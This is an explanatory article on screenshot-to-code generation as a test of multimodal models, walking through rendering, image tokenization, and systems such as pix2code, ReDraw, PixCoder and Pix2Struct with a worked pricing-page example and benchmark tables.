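# Screenshot-to-code generation as a test of multimodal models

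## What it takes to turn a picture of a web page into code

In screenshot-to-code generation, a model receives a screenshot of a user interface, most often a web page, and writes code that should reproduce its appearance in a browser. Today this is usually a multimodal model, a large language model that accepts images as well as text. Front-end developers do the same work by hand when a designer gives them a finished drawing of a page. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 150 systems in the wider field, which also includes hand-drawn sketches, software diagrams and pictures of bugs.

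Screenshot-to-code generation is a product, and researchers also use it to test multimodal models. To rebuild a page, a model has to interpret the picture and write code, and a computer can check the result. How well a score reflects a model's general ability depends on what the task requires, which is easiest to see with a small page.

### From code to pixels

Web pages rest on two languages. HTML (HyperText Markup Language) supplies the content and its nesting: the author wraps each piece of content in a pair of tags, such as `<p>` and `</p>` around a paragraph, and one pair can enclose others. CSS (Cascading Style Sheets) supplies the appearance, through rules that attach widths, colors and spacing to elements. Here is a complete page that offers three subscription plans:

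```html
<style>
  .plans { width: 400px; }
  .card  { width: 100%; padding: 10px 0; margin-bottom: 10px; background: lightgray; }
  .wide  { width: 120%; }
</style>
<h1>Plans</h1>
<div class="plans">
  <div class="card"><h2>Basic</h2><p>$5 a month</p></div>
  <div class="card wide"><h2>Plus</h2><p>$9 a month</p></div>
  <div class="card"><h2>Pro</h2><p>$20 a month</p></div>
</div>
```

A screenshot of a web page, taken in a window 640 pixels wide, shows the word "Plans" in large bold type at the top left of a white background. Three light-gray cards are stacked below it, aligned on the left. Each card has a name in bold and, below that, a price in smaller type. The Basic and Pro cards are 400 pixels wide. The Plus card between them is 480 pixels wide, so it sticks out on the right.

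The browser turns the code into this picture in several steps, together called rendering, which web.dev's *How browsers work* describes. It first parses the HTML into a tree of nodes called the DOM (Document Object Model) tree. In the example, the heading and the outer `div`, a plain box with no meaning of its own, branch from the body of the page. The three cards branch from the `div`, and a name and a price branch from each card. The browser then combines this tree with the CSS to make a render tree of rectangles with colors and dimensions. In the layout step, it calculates each rectangle's exact coordinates, and here it works out that 120% of 400 pixels is 480. Finally, it paints the page. Chrome for Developers' *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* explains that elements can overlap, so the browser has to draw them in the right order.

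A browser can render code as a picture, but it has no function that turns the picture of the Plans page back into the eleven lines above. A screenshot-to-code system has to propose code, which it can then render and compare with the original picture.

### From pixels to tokens

Language models operate on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Images enter the model as tokens too. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the company's recent models cover an image with patches of 32 × 32 pixels. An image needs ⌈width/32⌉ × ⌈height/32⌉ patches, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the company bills 1.2 tokens per patch for most of these models. At that rate, a 640 × 640 screenshot of the Plans page takes 20 × 20 = 400 patches, or 480 tokens. The patches don't line up with the design, so a single patch may contain the edge of a card, a strip of white and half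 a letter.

Web pages can be hard to fit into this scheme. The largest of the 719 real pages in *WebUIBench* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures 1,800 × 6,802 pixels and would take 12,141 patches. At its "original" setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts such an image without shrinking it, but the "high" setting has a limit of 2,500 patches, which reduces the image to less than half its width. Anthropic shrinks any image sent to its Claude models until the longer side is at most 2,576 pixels, even on the high-resolution tier. This page would end up about 680 pixels wide, with its 16-pixel body text reduced to about 6 pixels. Some apparently poor reading on long pages may therefore be due to pixels lost before the model receives the image.

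The model writes code one token at a time, a process called autoregressive generation. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image, the instruction and all the code it has written so far, and the system picks one and adds it to the text. None of the systems that Zhang and colleagues survey writes code by diffusion, the technique many image generators use to refine a whole picture out of noise. The order of writing matters because each token depends on the ones before it. On the Plans page the CSS comes first, so a model that follows this order has to write the `.wide` rule before any of the cards, and then apply it to the right card.

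The example also makes the task look easier than it is. It has 12 elements, as many as the smallest of the 484 real pages in the *Design2Code* test set (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Those pages average 158 elements, in trees 13 levels deep.

### Seeing, reading and writing in one request

The simplest way to pose the task is direct prompting, in which the model gets only the screenshot and an instruction to write the code. Si and colleagues point out that this requires the model to do everything at once, which for the Plans page takes three skills.

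The model has to see the elements and their arrangement: a heading, three cards in a column, left edges aligned, the middle card wider. A typical error is to make all three cards the same width. The page rendered from the model's code (the generated page) then looks tidy and resembles the original (the reference page) in everything but the width of the middle card. Current models are prone to small errors like this. On *MUIAnno* (2026), a benchmark of expert-annotated mobile screens, multimodal models captured the coarse layout of a screen better than its precise details, and they had trouble with small or closely packed components. OpenAI's own guide lists precise location and exact counting among its models' weaknesses.

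The model must also read the text, a separate task called optical character recognition (OCR). It has to copy "Plans", the names and the prices exactly. On this page, it is most likely to misread a price, such as "9 dollars" as "8 dollars", because the prices are in the smallest type. A model can guess a blurred "month" from the words around it, but nothing around a blurred 9 shows which digit it is. OpenAI still advises users to enlarge small text before sending an image.

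The model must then write valid nested code. If it sees and reads everything correctly but leaves out the `</div>` that closes the Basic card, the browser reports no error. Instead, it places the Plus and Pro cards inside the Basic card, whose gray background fills the gaps between them. The three cards merge into one gray block with a bulge in the middle. Such errors appear to be the least common of the three kinds today. *MV-Bench* (2026), which tests models on building interfaces out of several linked charts, counts broken HTML and CSS among layout errors, which occurred less often than mistakes in data or interaction.

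Lin and colleagues divide the task differently. They group seeing and reading under perception, and they test programming by having models correct syntax errors and edit snippets. They also add an ability missing from the list above, which is matching a picture to the piece of code that produced it. Developers need this ability to repair a page, because they have to find the code responsible for a fault they see in the picture.

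The finished page does not show which skill failed. A model that makes the Plus card the same width as the others may still have seen that it was wider. In *Pattern over Pixels*, Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) gave models a screenshot and its HTML with one width blanked out, and asked for the missing value. In one case the screenshot showed a stack of forum posts with one card wider than the rest, much like the Plans page. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 noted in its reasoning that the card extended past its container, worked out a width of about 118%, rounded that to 120%, and then answered 100% to match the other cards. Nguyen and colleagues call this tendency pattern-completion bias. The model had measured the card correctly, but someone who saw only its wrong answer would have thought it had misread the screenshot.

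### Why evaluators like the task

Most vision tests need people to prepare the correct answers first. An OCR test needs a transcript, and a button-detection test needs hand-drawn boxes around the buttons. In screenshot-to-code generation, the input screenshot is also the reference, so an evaluator can render the model's code and score it by comparing the result with the screenshot. Zhang and colleagues think this sets the task apart from related ones, because the score is automatic and repeatable and can also serve as a reward in training.

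*Image2Struct* (Roberts, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this round trip. A model writes code from an image, a renderer turns the code into a new image, and an automatic measure scores the similarity of the two images from 0 to 1. Any code that reproduces the image gets the full score, and code that does not render scores zero. Because the method doesn't need the original code, Roberts and colleagues could also apply it to sheet music, for which they had only the printed pages.

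The web also supplies test and training material in bulk, because collecting code and rendering it is far more practical than paying developers to implement millions of designs. Zhang and colleagues describe how this worked for WebCode2M, a set of 2.56 million pairs of screenshots and code. Its builders took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, stripped out scripts and hidden elements, and rendered what remained. Rendering took about 80% of the processing time. A scoring model trained on a few thousand human ratings then discarded the lowest-scoring 52.5% of the rendered pages.

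A model may also have seen a public page and its code during training, so a good copy could come partly from memory. To address this, Roberts and colleagues used only recent pages. All 900 were uploaded to GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, in January and February 2024. Models trained later may have seen those pages, but the same program can download new ones.

### What a screenshot leaves open

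Given a picture I, the task is to find code c such that render(c), the picture that c produces, equals I. Many different programs produce the same picture, and the picture gives no basis for choosing among them. For example, the Plus card looks the same with `width: 480px` as with `width: 120%`. The outer `div` has no color or border, so it is invisible in the screenshot, and a model could omit it and set each card's width in pixels. Zhang and colleagues point out that, in general, a screenshot shows the leaves of the layout tree but not the containers.

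For this reason, comparing code as text is a poor way to score it, as Si and colleagues argue. It can give a low score to code that renders the same page, as with `480px` and `120%` on the Plans page, and a high score to code that renders a different one, as with `120%` and `100%`, which differ by one digit.

Two programs that look identical at one window size can look different at another. If the outer box has `max-width: 400px` instead of `width: 400px`, the page looks the same in a window 640 pixels wide. On a phone 320 pixels wide, the Basic and Pro cards shrink to fit with `max-width` but run off the edge of the screen with `width`. One screenshot cannot show which behavior the designer wanted. *Screen Parsing* (2021) explains that when a system only detects elements and records their positions, the code it generates often fixes every control at absolute coordinates and cannot adapt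 to a new screen size. The paper's system recovers a hierarchy first, then generates the code from it. The resulting code can adapt, but the hierarchy is still an inference about how the original was built.

A screenshot doesn't show how a page behaves. The Plus card may link to a checkout page, change color when the pointer rests on it, or do nothing. In *Beyond NL2Code*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) list event logic, state changes, component boundaries, data flow and error handling among the things a static screenshot hides. They argue that a web interface must be correct across a set of states, not just in a single view, so only tests that operate the page can establish that it works.

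Even for visible text, a screenshot shows only part of the meaning. The word "Plus" is bold because `<h2>` marks it as a heading, and screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, rely on such tags to move from heading to heading. A plain `div` with large bold type could look identical in the screenshot, but screen readers wouldn't recognize it as a heading.

Many programs can produce the same picture at a given window size, so a close visual match shows only that the model found one of them, not that it recovered the original source. For the same reason, code that differs from the original is not necessarily wrong.

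Jo (2026), in *Secret MCP*, proposes making the guesswork explicit. The system has a model write a design specification from screenshots and label each claim as measured, observed, inferred or unknown. On the Plans page, the 480 pixels would be measured, the word "Plus" observed, the rule `width: 120%` inferred, and the effect of a click unknown. In three model-written specifications, Jo found more inferred claims than measured or observed ones. This fits the argument, though the sample is small and Jo checked the specifications' form, not their accuracy. Ordinary code has no place for such labels, so a model has to write some width for the Plus card, and a comparison of pictures gives `120%` and `480px` the same score.

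## Tests on synthetic screens: pix2code and the converters before and after it

Converters built before multimodal models avoided most of this guesswork by narrowing the task. Some recognized only a few kinds of element, and others worked only on screens that a program had generated. They scored well on such screens but worse on real ones.

### Hand-written rules

In *Reverse Engineering Mobile Application User Interfaces With REMAUI* (2015), Nguyen and Csallner presented a rule-based system that turns a screenshot of a phone app into Android code. REMAUI first runs Tesseract, an off-the-shelf OCR program, on the screenshot. Tesseract works best on pages that are mostly text. On app screens it also reports words where there are none, for example in the profile pictures of a chat list, so REMAUI applies six rules to remove them. One rule drops any word with a confidence of 0.4 or less, and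 another drops any that runs past the edge of the screen. Nguyen and Csallner set the thresholds by trial and error on a small set of images.

REMAUI uses edge detection to find everything that is not text. Moran, Bernal-Cárdenas and colleagues rebuilt this part for their own system and describe it in *Machine Learning-Based Prototyping of Graphical User Interfaces for Mobile Apps* (2018). An algorithm marks the edges of objects, thickens them until neighboring edges merge, and puts a box around each merged shape. On the Plans page, OCR would find seven pieces of text and edge detection would find three gray boxes. REMAUI then merges the two sets of results, groups repeated items into lists, and writes and compiles the code.

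On 488 screenshots from more than 100 popular apps, the screens REMAUI generated resembled the originals, both pixel by pixel and in their hierarchy of elements. The pixel similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because REMAUI classifies everything as text or image. It copies a button as a picture of a button, which looks right but is the wrong kind of element. Robinson (2019) adds in *sketch2code* that such systems are slow to extend, because a programmer has to work out how to recognize each new kind of element.

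### Learning from rendered formulas

Researchers can also render existing code and train a neural network to recover the code from the picture, instead of writing rules. Deng, Kanervisto and colleagues (2016) did this in *Image-to-Markup Generation with Coarse-to-Fine Attention* for mathematical formulas in LaTeX, which many scientists use to typeset them. They extracted 103,556 formulas from published papers and rendered each one. The network learned from these pairs of pictures and code to write LaTeX one token at a time, with no other information about the language.

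The model begins with a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over the image and produces a grid of features, each describing one region. A second network reads along each row of the grid, so every cell also carries information about its position. For each token, the model gives every cell a weight and takes the weighted average of the cells. This step, called attention, lets the model draw on the region around a symbol while writing that symbol.

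Deng and colleagues rendered the output and counted a formula as correct only if its picture matched the original, apart from shifts of less than five pixels. The model matched 77.46% of the test formulas, while INFTY, an older system that combines symbol recognition with structural analysis, matched 15.60%. When the model could attend only to a coarse grid, its rate fell to 44.40%.

They also measured how much of a formula a model can guess without the picture. Their measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model has to choose among at each step. It was 5.22 for a model that read only the LaTeX written so far, and 1.11 for a model that also saw the picture. A model can therefore get many LaTeX tokens right without looking at the picture. The same is true of interface code, and more so of the simplified code that the next system wrote.

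### How pix2code works

*pix2code* (Beltramelli, 2017) applied this kind of learning to whole screens. The system combines a network that encodes the screenshot, a network that encodes the code written so far, a decoder that predicts the next token, and an ordinary compiler.

pix2code first resizes the screenshot to 256 × 256 pixels, whatever its original proportions. A 640 × 640 screenshot of the Plans page would shrink to 40% of its width and height, so the 400-pixel cards would be 160 pixels wide and the Plus card 192. A CNN then turns the whole image into 1,024 numbers. Unlike Deng and colleagues' model, pix2code has no grid to attend to, and it uses these same numbers for every token.

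The code written so far goes through an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory along. At step *t* the memory is

```
c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · (new content)
```

where the gates f_t and i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token and its previous output. With f_t near 1 and i_t near 0, the memory stays almost unchanged. The network can use this to keep track of an open bracket until it is time to close it. The LSTM reads a window of the last 48 tokens, which Beltramelli chose as a compromise between long memory and computing cost.

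The decoder is another LSTM. With I for the image and x_t for the token at step *t*, the whole model is:

```
p       = CNN(I)               the image as 1,024 numbers
q_t     = LSTM(x_t)            the code so far
r_t     = (p, q_t)             both, joined end to end
y_t     = softmax(LSTM′(r_t))  a probability for every token
x_(t+1) = y_t                  the chosen token joins the code
```

Softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the model's 109 million parameters to raise the probability of the correct next token, and the window always holds the correct preceding tokens. When the model generates code, the window holds the model's own earlier output, including any mistakes.

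pix2code does not write HTML. It writes in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language made for a single purpose, in this case naming the parts of a screen and their nesting. Beltramelli's language leaves out the wording of labels altogether. Here is how the Plans page might look in an illustrative language of this kind, whose words are invented for the example:

```
title
stack {
  card { heading, text }
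  wide-card { heading, text }
  card { heading, text }
}
```

The program has 22 tokens, counting brackets and commas, from a vocabulary of nine. It contains no numbers, so the wider Plus card needs its own word, `wide-card`. The compiler replaces each word with a fixed piece of code: `card` might become `<div class="card">`, and `wide-card` might become `<div class="card wide">`. With a different compiler and a model trained on matching screens, the same approach produces Storyboard files for iOS or XML for Android. pix2code's compiler inserts random text for labels, so the compiled Plans page would have three cards but no "Basic" and no "$9 a month".

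Generation starts with a window of 47 blanks and a marker that signals the start of a program. At each step, the system picks a token, adds it on the right of the window and drops the leftmost item:

| Step | End of the window | Next token | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | `title` | every program starts this way |
| 2 | start marker, `title` | `stack` | the language |
| 4 | `stack`, `{` | `card` | the picture: a card of normal width |
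| 5 | `{`, `card` | `{` | the language |
| 10 | `text`, `}` | `wide-card` | the picture: the next card sticks out |
| 16 | `text`, `}` | `card` | the picture: a third card, of normal width |
| 22 | `text`, `}` | `}` | the picture: there are no more cards |
| 23 | `}`, `}` | end marker | the language |

The window ends in the same two tokens at steps 10, 16 and 22, but the correct next token is different each time. The model has to work out from the rest of the window how many cards it has already written, then combine that count with the information about the next card in the 1,024 numbers. Beltramelli reports that pix2code had some difficulty with long lists of components and sometimes chose the wrong color or style.

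### What "over 77% accuracy" measures

Beltramelli knew of no dataset that paired screenshots with their source code when he built pix2code, so he wrote a program that generates random screens in the DSL, compiles them and renders them. For each platform, he used 1,500 of these screens for training and another 250 for testing. The error is the share of wrong tokens over the whole test set, and any difference in length between the generated program and the correct one also counts as error. The table shows the results for greedy decoding, in which the system always takes the most probable next token.

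| Platform | Possible screens | Tokens per test screen | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS | 2.6 million | about 64 | 22.73% |
| Android | 21 million | about 57 | 22.34% |
| Web | 310,000 | about 96 | 12.14% |

The abstract's "over 77% of accuracy" is 100% minus the iOS error, the largest of the three error rates. Beltramelli's figure is the share of tokens that were correct, so its closeness to Deng and colleagues' 77.46%, the share of whole formulas that came out right, is a coincidence.

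An error rate of 12.14% on a web screen of 96 tokens is about 12 wrong tokens per screen on average. From that average alone, the share of the 250 test screens that were completely correct could be anywhere from zero, if the errors were spread evenly, to about 88%, if they were concentrated in screens with every token wrong. Beltramelli doesn't report how many screens were completely correct.

Many tokens are also easy to predict. The web generator can produce 310,000 different screens, so 19 yes-or-no questions can identify any one of them (2¹⁹ is 524,288). A program has about 96 tokens, so most of them must follow from the ones before.

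The small language for the Plans page shows how this affects a score. If every training page has a title and a stack, and every card has a heading and a line of text, then only four of the 22 tokens depend on the picture: the three that name a kind of card and the bracket that ends the stack. A model that writes `card` in place of `wide-card` gets 21 of 22 tokens right, or 95%, even though it misses the page's only unusual feature. A model that leaves out the last card gets one token wrong and writes six too few, for a score of 68%.

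Beltramelli also tried beam search, which extends several partial programs at once and returns the most probable complete one. With five candidates, the error on Android rose from 22.34% to 40.93%. In these runs, programs that the model gave higher probability were often worse.

### Higher scores on the same screens

Huang and Liao (2020), in *Automatically Generating Codes from Graphical Screenshots Based on Deep Autocoder*, blamed pix2code's errors on its lack of attention, because it bases every token on the whole image. Adding a standard attention mechanism to pix2code did not help, so they stopped generating code token by token. Their system, PixCoder, describes a screen as a set of facts that are either true or false. An iOS screen in Beltramelli's data has at most eight rows, each with up to four controls of five possible types, and a footer with up to four controls of four possible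 types. That makes 8 × 4 × 5 + 4 × 4 = 176 possible facts, which Huang and Liao cut to 72 by dropping combinations that never occur. A CNN estimates which of the 72 are true, and fixed rules turn the result into a valid program.

Huang and Liao report an accuracy of over 95% on Beltramelli's synthetic test sets, but they also measure accuracy differently. They convert the generated and the correct program into trees, count the nodes that match, and divide by the average size of the two trees. If a node is wrong, everything below it counts as wrong too. On the Plans page, writing `card` for `wide-card` makes that card, its heading and its text wrong, which leaves 9 of 12 nodes (including one for the whole page), or 75%. By token count, the same mistake lowered accuracy by only 5%.

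Huang and Liao also scored random programs that obey the grammar but have nothing to do with the screenshot. These are the average similarities, with greedy decoding for pix2code:

| Test set | Random valid program | pix2code | PixCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 62.9% | 88.6% | 98.7% |
| iOS | 70.3% | 87.6% | 95.6% |
| Android | 65.8% | 85.1% | 98.2% |

A program that ignores the picture scores between 63% and 70%, so only the top third of the scale measures what a model got from the image. From that baseline, pix2code covers between 56% and 69% of the distance to a perfect score, and PixCoder covers between 85% and 96%. The averages still understate the difference between the two models. On one Android screen that Huang and Liao show, PixCoder made one error and pix2code made eight, but their scores differ by less than 13 percentage points.

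PixCoder's score depends on having the test data's layout built into the system. Huang and Liao acknowledge that the method works only on very regular data with clearly defined areas, and that real screens are more complex than the ones they used. A page with a ninth row would need a new form. PixCoder's result shows that a classifier that fills in 72 blanks can nearly solve Beltramelli's test, so the test is a poor measure of general skill at writing code.

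A popular tutorial on the blog of FloydHub, a platform for training neural networks, reached a similar score with an approach closer to pix2code. Its final version uses 17 simplified tokens and the same generated web pages. According to the documentation of the accompanying code, *Screenshot to code*, this version is 97% accurate and is the only one that can handle designs it has not seen before, though these also come from Beltramelli's generator. Another version, which writes raw HTML, cannot handle arbitrary websites.

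### What happened on real screens and real drawings

Moran and colleagues took their data from real apps. Their system, ReDraw, downloads popular Android apps, operates them automatically and records each screen with the type and position of every component. They gathered 14,382 screens and 191,300 labeled components from 6,538 apps. To convert a design to code, ReDraw first finds the components, either from the design file or with REMAUI's edge detection. A CNN then assigns each component one of 15 types, such as button or checkbox. Finally, ReDraw arranges the components in containers by looking up the most similar groupings in the recorded apps.

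Like pix2code's headline figure, ReDraw's 91% measures accuracy on individual parts. Its CNN correctly identified the type of 91.1% of test components, compared with 64.7% for a simpler classifier. About 80% of those components are plain text or images, which it recognized 94% and 93% of the time, respectively. It was right on only 56% of progress bars and 52% of toggle buttons. Moran and colleagues attribute this to the range of styles these components come in. A progress bar, for example, can be a long strip or a spinning wheel.

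They then ran ReDraw, pix2code and their own rebuilt version of REMAUI on 83 screens from 32 popular Android apps. pix2code's output had a significantly higher average pixel error than that of either other tool. Moran and colleagues attribute this mainly to its artificial training data, which limited it to a rigid, predefined set of components. pix2code and REMAUI also produced hierarchies that were too shallow, with too few containers, whereas those from one variant of ReDraw generally needed fewer than ten edits to match the real ones. That variant had an advantage because it received the exact position of every component from the running app.

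The comparison puts pix2code at a disadvantage because Moran and colleagues could not train it on their real screens. The model needs programs in its own language, and Beltramelli had not published a way to translate existing apps into it. The test therefore shows that a model trained on synthetic screens failed on real ones, but not how the same network would have done with real training data. Still, the translation is needed only because pix2code uses a special language. Nobody writes apps in that language, so only a generator can supply examples in bulk.

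The comparison also exposed a weakness in the pixel score. REMAUI beat ReDraw on mean squared error, although it sorts components only into text and images. REMAUI can copy a button as a picture, which reproduces its pixels exactly, while ReDraw tries to create an actual button and may get its style slightly wrong.

Robinson's experiment came closer to isolating the effect of synthetic data. His sketch2code takes a photo of a wireframe, a rough hand drawing in which, for example, a crossed box stands for an image. Robinson started from 1,750 real website templates, rather than made-up layouts like Beltramelli's, and used a program to turn them into sketches. The program replaced each element with one of 90 small drawings, 18 for each of five kinds of element, and shifted, scaled and rotated the drawing by up to 2.5%.

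He then built two converters. One uses hand-written rules, much as REMAUI does. For example, it treats a rectangle that contains three or four triangles as an image. The other uses a neural network that labels every pixel of the sketch with the kind of element it belongs to. On synthetic sketches the network was clearly better, finding images with an F1 score of 0.81 against 0.52 for the rules. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of elements found. Robinson also asked 22 web designers and developers which converter's pages best matched the sketches, and all of them chose the network's.

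The same 22 people then drew their own wireframes on paper with a ballpoint pen, using the same five symbols. Both converters, unchanged since the first test, processed the drawings. This time 15 of the 22 preferred the rule-based converter and 7 the network, reversing the earlier ranking. Robinson suspects that 90 element drawings were too few to cover the ways people draw, and proposes collecting more from a wider group, but did not test this. The sample is small and all the judges worked for one company. Preferences were also weaker in the second test, so the result is stronger evidence that the network lost its lead than that the rule-based converter was good.

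### Why the scores did not carry over

pix2code's training and test screens come from the same generator, so every test screen is a new arrangement of familiar parts. A correct answer shows that the network can tell those parts apart and put them in order. Nothing in the test is of a kind that the network has never encountered, whereas real pages have such elements all the time.

More training cannot overcome the language's limits, because the compiler can produce only what the vocabulary has words for. Robinson notes that pix2code ignores the widths of elements and places them on a fixed grid. It could not reproduce the Plus card's 480-pixel width unless someone had added a word for it. Adding words soon becomes impractical: five widths, five colors and an optional border already require 50 different words for a card. FloydHub's tutorial describes a similar problem with an archive of 38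 million old Geocities sites. Its author had not anticipated the work of cutting down their vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, and the version that worked had a vocabulary of 17 tokens.

Length is another obstacle. Robinson argues that HTML is too deeply nested for a model with a fixed window, because the model needs the opening tag in its window to write the matching closing tag. He gives pix2code's window as 72 tokens, but Beltramelli gives it as 48. Beltramelli's web programs are about 96 tokens long, twice his figure for the window. The HTML of the real pages in the Design2Code test set would be several times longer.

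pix2code's first step would shrink the largest page in WebUIBench so much that its 16-pixel text would be less than one pixel high. This would not affect pix2code's score, which ignores the text of labels, so the score doesn't test reading at all. It tests code writing only in part, because the compiler supplies the HTML and CSS.

More powerful networks have not closed the gap between synthetic and real pages. *Advancing Code Generation from Visual Designs through Transformer-Based Architectures* (Calò and De Russis, 2025) evaluates two newer models built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Both did well on synthetic mockups and sketches but struggled with the complexity of real websites. *WebUI-95* (Calò and De Russis, 2026) describes a long-standing trade-off between the quality and the scale of training data, with pix2code's small, clean datasets at one end.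 Later projects dropped pix2code's special language but handled the trade-off in different ways. WebSight stayed with synthetic pages, now in ordinary HTML, while Pix2Struct learned from screenshots of real ones.

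## Pretraining experiments: Pix2Struct and learning to read screenshots

In *Pix2Struct* (2023), Lee, Joshi and colleagues trained a model to turn a screenshot into a bare outline of its contents. This was meant to prepare the model to answer questions about documents and charts and to describe app screens. Despite the similarity of its name to pix2code, the original model does not write web pages, but other researchers later trained it further to do so, as *WebCode2M* (2024) describes.

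In this kind of training, a model first learns from a very large set of general examples (pretraining), then trains more briefly on one particular task (fine-tuning). Pix2Struct tests whether pretraining on screenshots makes a model better at other visual tasks, so it provides a different kind of evidence from a benchmark score.

### The outline of the Plans page

Lee and colleagues took their pages from the web addresses in C4, a public corpus for training language models. They paired 80 million screenshots, each 1,024 pixels wide, with the HTML behind them and then condensed the HTML. They kept the nodes of the DOM tree that show something, or contain something that does, and removed boxes that only wrap one other box. Within each node they kept the text, the file names of images and the alt text, a short description that a page's author can attach to an image. They dropped tags, styles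 and links. By these rules, the Plans page becomes:

```
<<Plans>
 <<<Basic> <$5 a month>>
  <<Plus> <$9 a month>>
  <<Pro> <$20 a month>>>>
```

Each pair of angle brackets is one node, and the outermost pair is the body of the page. The outline keeps the text and the nesting but leaves out the gray background, the heading tags and the 120% width. Because it records no widths, a model can write it perfectly without detecting that the Plus card sticks out. By contrast, the small language that stood in for pix2code's had a word for the wide card but none for the text on it.

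The outline can have at most 1,024 characters. If a page's outline would be longer, a program picks the largest branch of the tree that fits and draws a box on the screenshot around the region that branch covers. On the Plans page, it might pick the outer `div` and draw the box around the three cards.

### What the model practices

Lee and colleagues cover half of the text in the chosen region with masks, but the model must still write the complete outline. Different parts of the outline then call for different skills. Suppose that the masks on the Plans page hide "$9" on the Plus card and "a month" on the Pro card, and that the Plus card also has a star icon with alt text:

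| Part of the outline | In the screenshot | How the model can get it | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Basic` | visible | by reading it | OCR |
| `a month` (Pro) | masked | from the wording of the other prices | language modeling |
| `$9` | masked | only by guessing, perhaps a number between 5 and 20 | language modeling |
| `img_alt=Star` | the icon is visible, the word is not | by recognizing the icon | captioning |

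Language modeling means predicting text from the text around it. Deng and colleagues had measured how well a model can guess LaTeX without seeing the formula, and masking requires that kind of guessing during pretraining. Masking also rewards the model for inventing plausible text. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, from a law firm's page, the model wrote "(904) 222-2222" in place of two different phone numbers, probably because masks covered them.

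Before training on web pages, the model goes through a warm-up of 30,000 steps in which it learns to transcribe text from images. The images contain snippets from books, up to 128 bytes long, in random fonts and colors on a white background. Lee and colleagues found that without this warm-up the main training could be unstable and slow.

They also changed how the image enters the model. Image models of the time usually stretched every picture to a fixed size, as pix2code did. Pix2Struct instead keeps the proportions and scales each image up or down to yield as many patches of 16 × 16 pixels as its budget allows. With a budget of N patches, the calculation is:

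```
scale   = √(N · 16 · 16 / (width · height))
columns = ⌊scale · width / 16⌋
rows    = ⌊scale · height / 16⌋
```

The brackets mean rounding down. The pretraining budget is 2,048 patches, so a 640 × 640 screenshot of the Plans page grows by a factor of 1.13 and yields 45 × 45 = 2,025 patches. The largest page in WebUIBench would shrink to about a fifth of its width, leaving its 16-pixel text about 3 pixels high. Pix2Struct can be fine-tuned with a larger budget without changing the model. On questions about scanned documents, the gains from a larger budget clearly diminished only beyond about a million pixels, or 4,096 patches.

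### Results on nine other tasks

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model on nine tasks. They put every input into the image, drawing the question as a header above the chart or document. For RefExp, where the model has to find the app screen component that a phrase refers to, they drew a box around one candidate at a time and trained the model to answer "true" or "false".

The table mainly compares Pix2Struct with Donut, an earlier model that also works from pixels alone and was pretrained to transcribe the text in document images. The table also shows the best earlier system for each task that used extra tools or data, such as a separate OCR program. The Pix2Struct figures are for its larger version, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

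| Task | Donut | Pix2Struct | Best earlier system with extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (questions about charts) | 41.8 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 30.8 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| OCR-VQA (book covers) | 66.0 | 71.3 | 67.5 |
| RefExp (finding a component on a screen) | – | 94.2 | 90.8 |
| Widget Captioning (describing a component) | 127.4 | 136.7 | 97.0 |
| Screen2Words (describing a screen) | 56.4 | 109.4 | 64.3 |
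| TextCaps (describing photos that contain text) | 74.4 | 95.5 | 160.4 |
| DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) | 67.5 | 76.6 | 84.7 |
| InfographicVQA (questions about infographics) | 11.6 | 40.0 | 47.4 |

Scores on the three description tasks measure overlap with human descriptions and can exceed 100. Scores on the two document tasks at the bottom measure how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer. The remaining scores count correct answers.

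Pix2Struct had the best result on six of the nine tasks among single models trained for one task. Three of the six are on app screens and two on charts and diagrams, for which there was little specialized training data. It lost on documents, where OCR programs were mature. A language model given the OCR text and its position, but not the picture, scored 81.0 on DocVQA, also ahead of Pix2Struct. DocVQA is thus largely a test of accurate reading, and a model that learned to read from screenshots did not yet read as well as a dedicated program. On photos, the best model had 17 billion parameters and was trained on more than 10 billion captioned images.

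Pretraining on web pages does not fully explain Pix2Struct's lead over Donut, because the two models also treat images differently. Donut scales every image to fixed proportions, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this explains its score of 11.6 on infographics, which are often very long and narrow.

### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much it contributed. Lee and colleagues ran their ablations on the smaller Pix2Struct model, which has 282 million parameters. They pretrained every variant for 100,000 steps and scored it on validation sets, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

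| Pretraining | DocVQA | Widget Captioning | TextCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.8 | 137.5 | 84.2 |
| Without the warm-up | 56.2 | 128.0 | 71.7 |
| Without masks | 55.7 | 129.4 | 77.4 |
| Without screenshot parsing | 12.2 | 35.1 | 24.2 |

The variant in the last row, trained without screenshot parsing, spent all 100,000 steps on the warm-up. It had read short snippets on white backgrounds and had never seen a column, a menu or a photograph. Its collapse shows that snippets are no substitute for real web pages, but not whether plain transcription of those pages would have worked nearly as well as the nested outline. Donut's 67.5 on DocVQA suggests that transcribing more realistic documents already provides much of the benefit, though that figure comes from a different test set and a different model. The 12 points that masks added on DocVQA are better isolated, because the variant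 without masks saw the same kind of pages and wrote the same kind of outline.

These results establish that, in small models of 2022, learning to parse screenshots taught skills that carried over to charts, diagrams and documents. They don't establish that a model with a high screenshot-to-code score has those skills. Pix2Struct did not do especially well on its own pretraining task. Its outlines scored 30 for the smaller version and 32 for the larger one on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs to 100, partly because half of the text was hidden. A model can learn a lot from a task on which it still scores poorly, so its score on the task is a weak measure of how much it learned.

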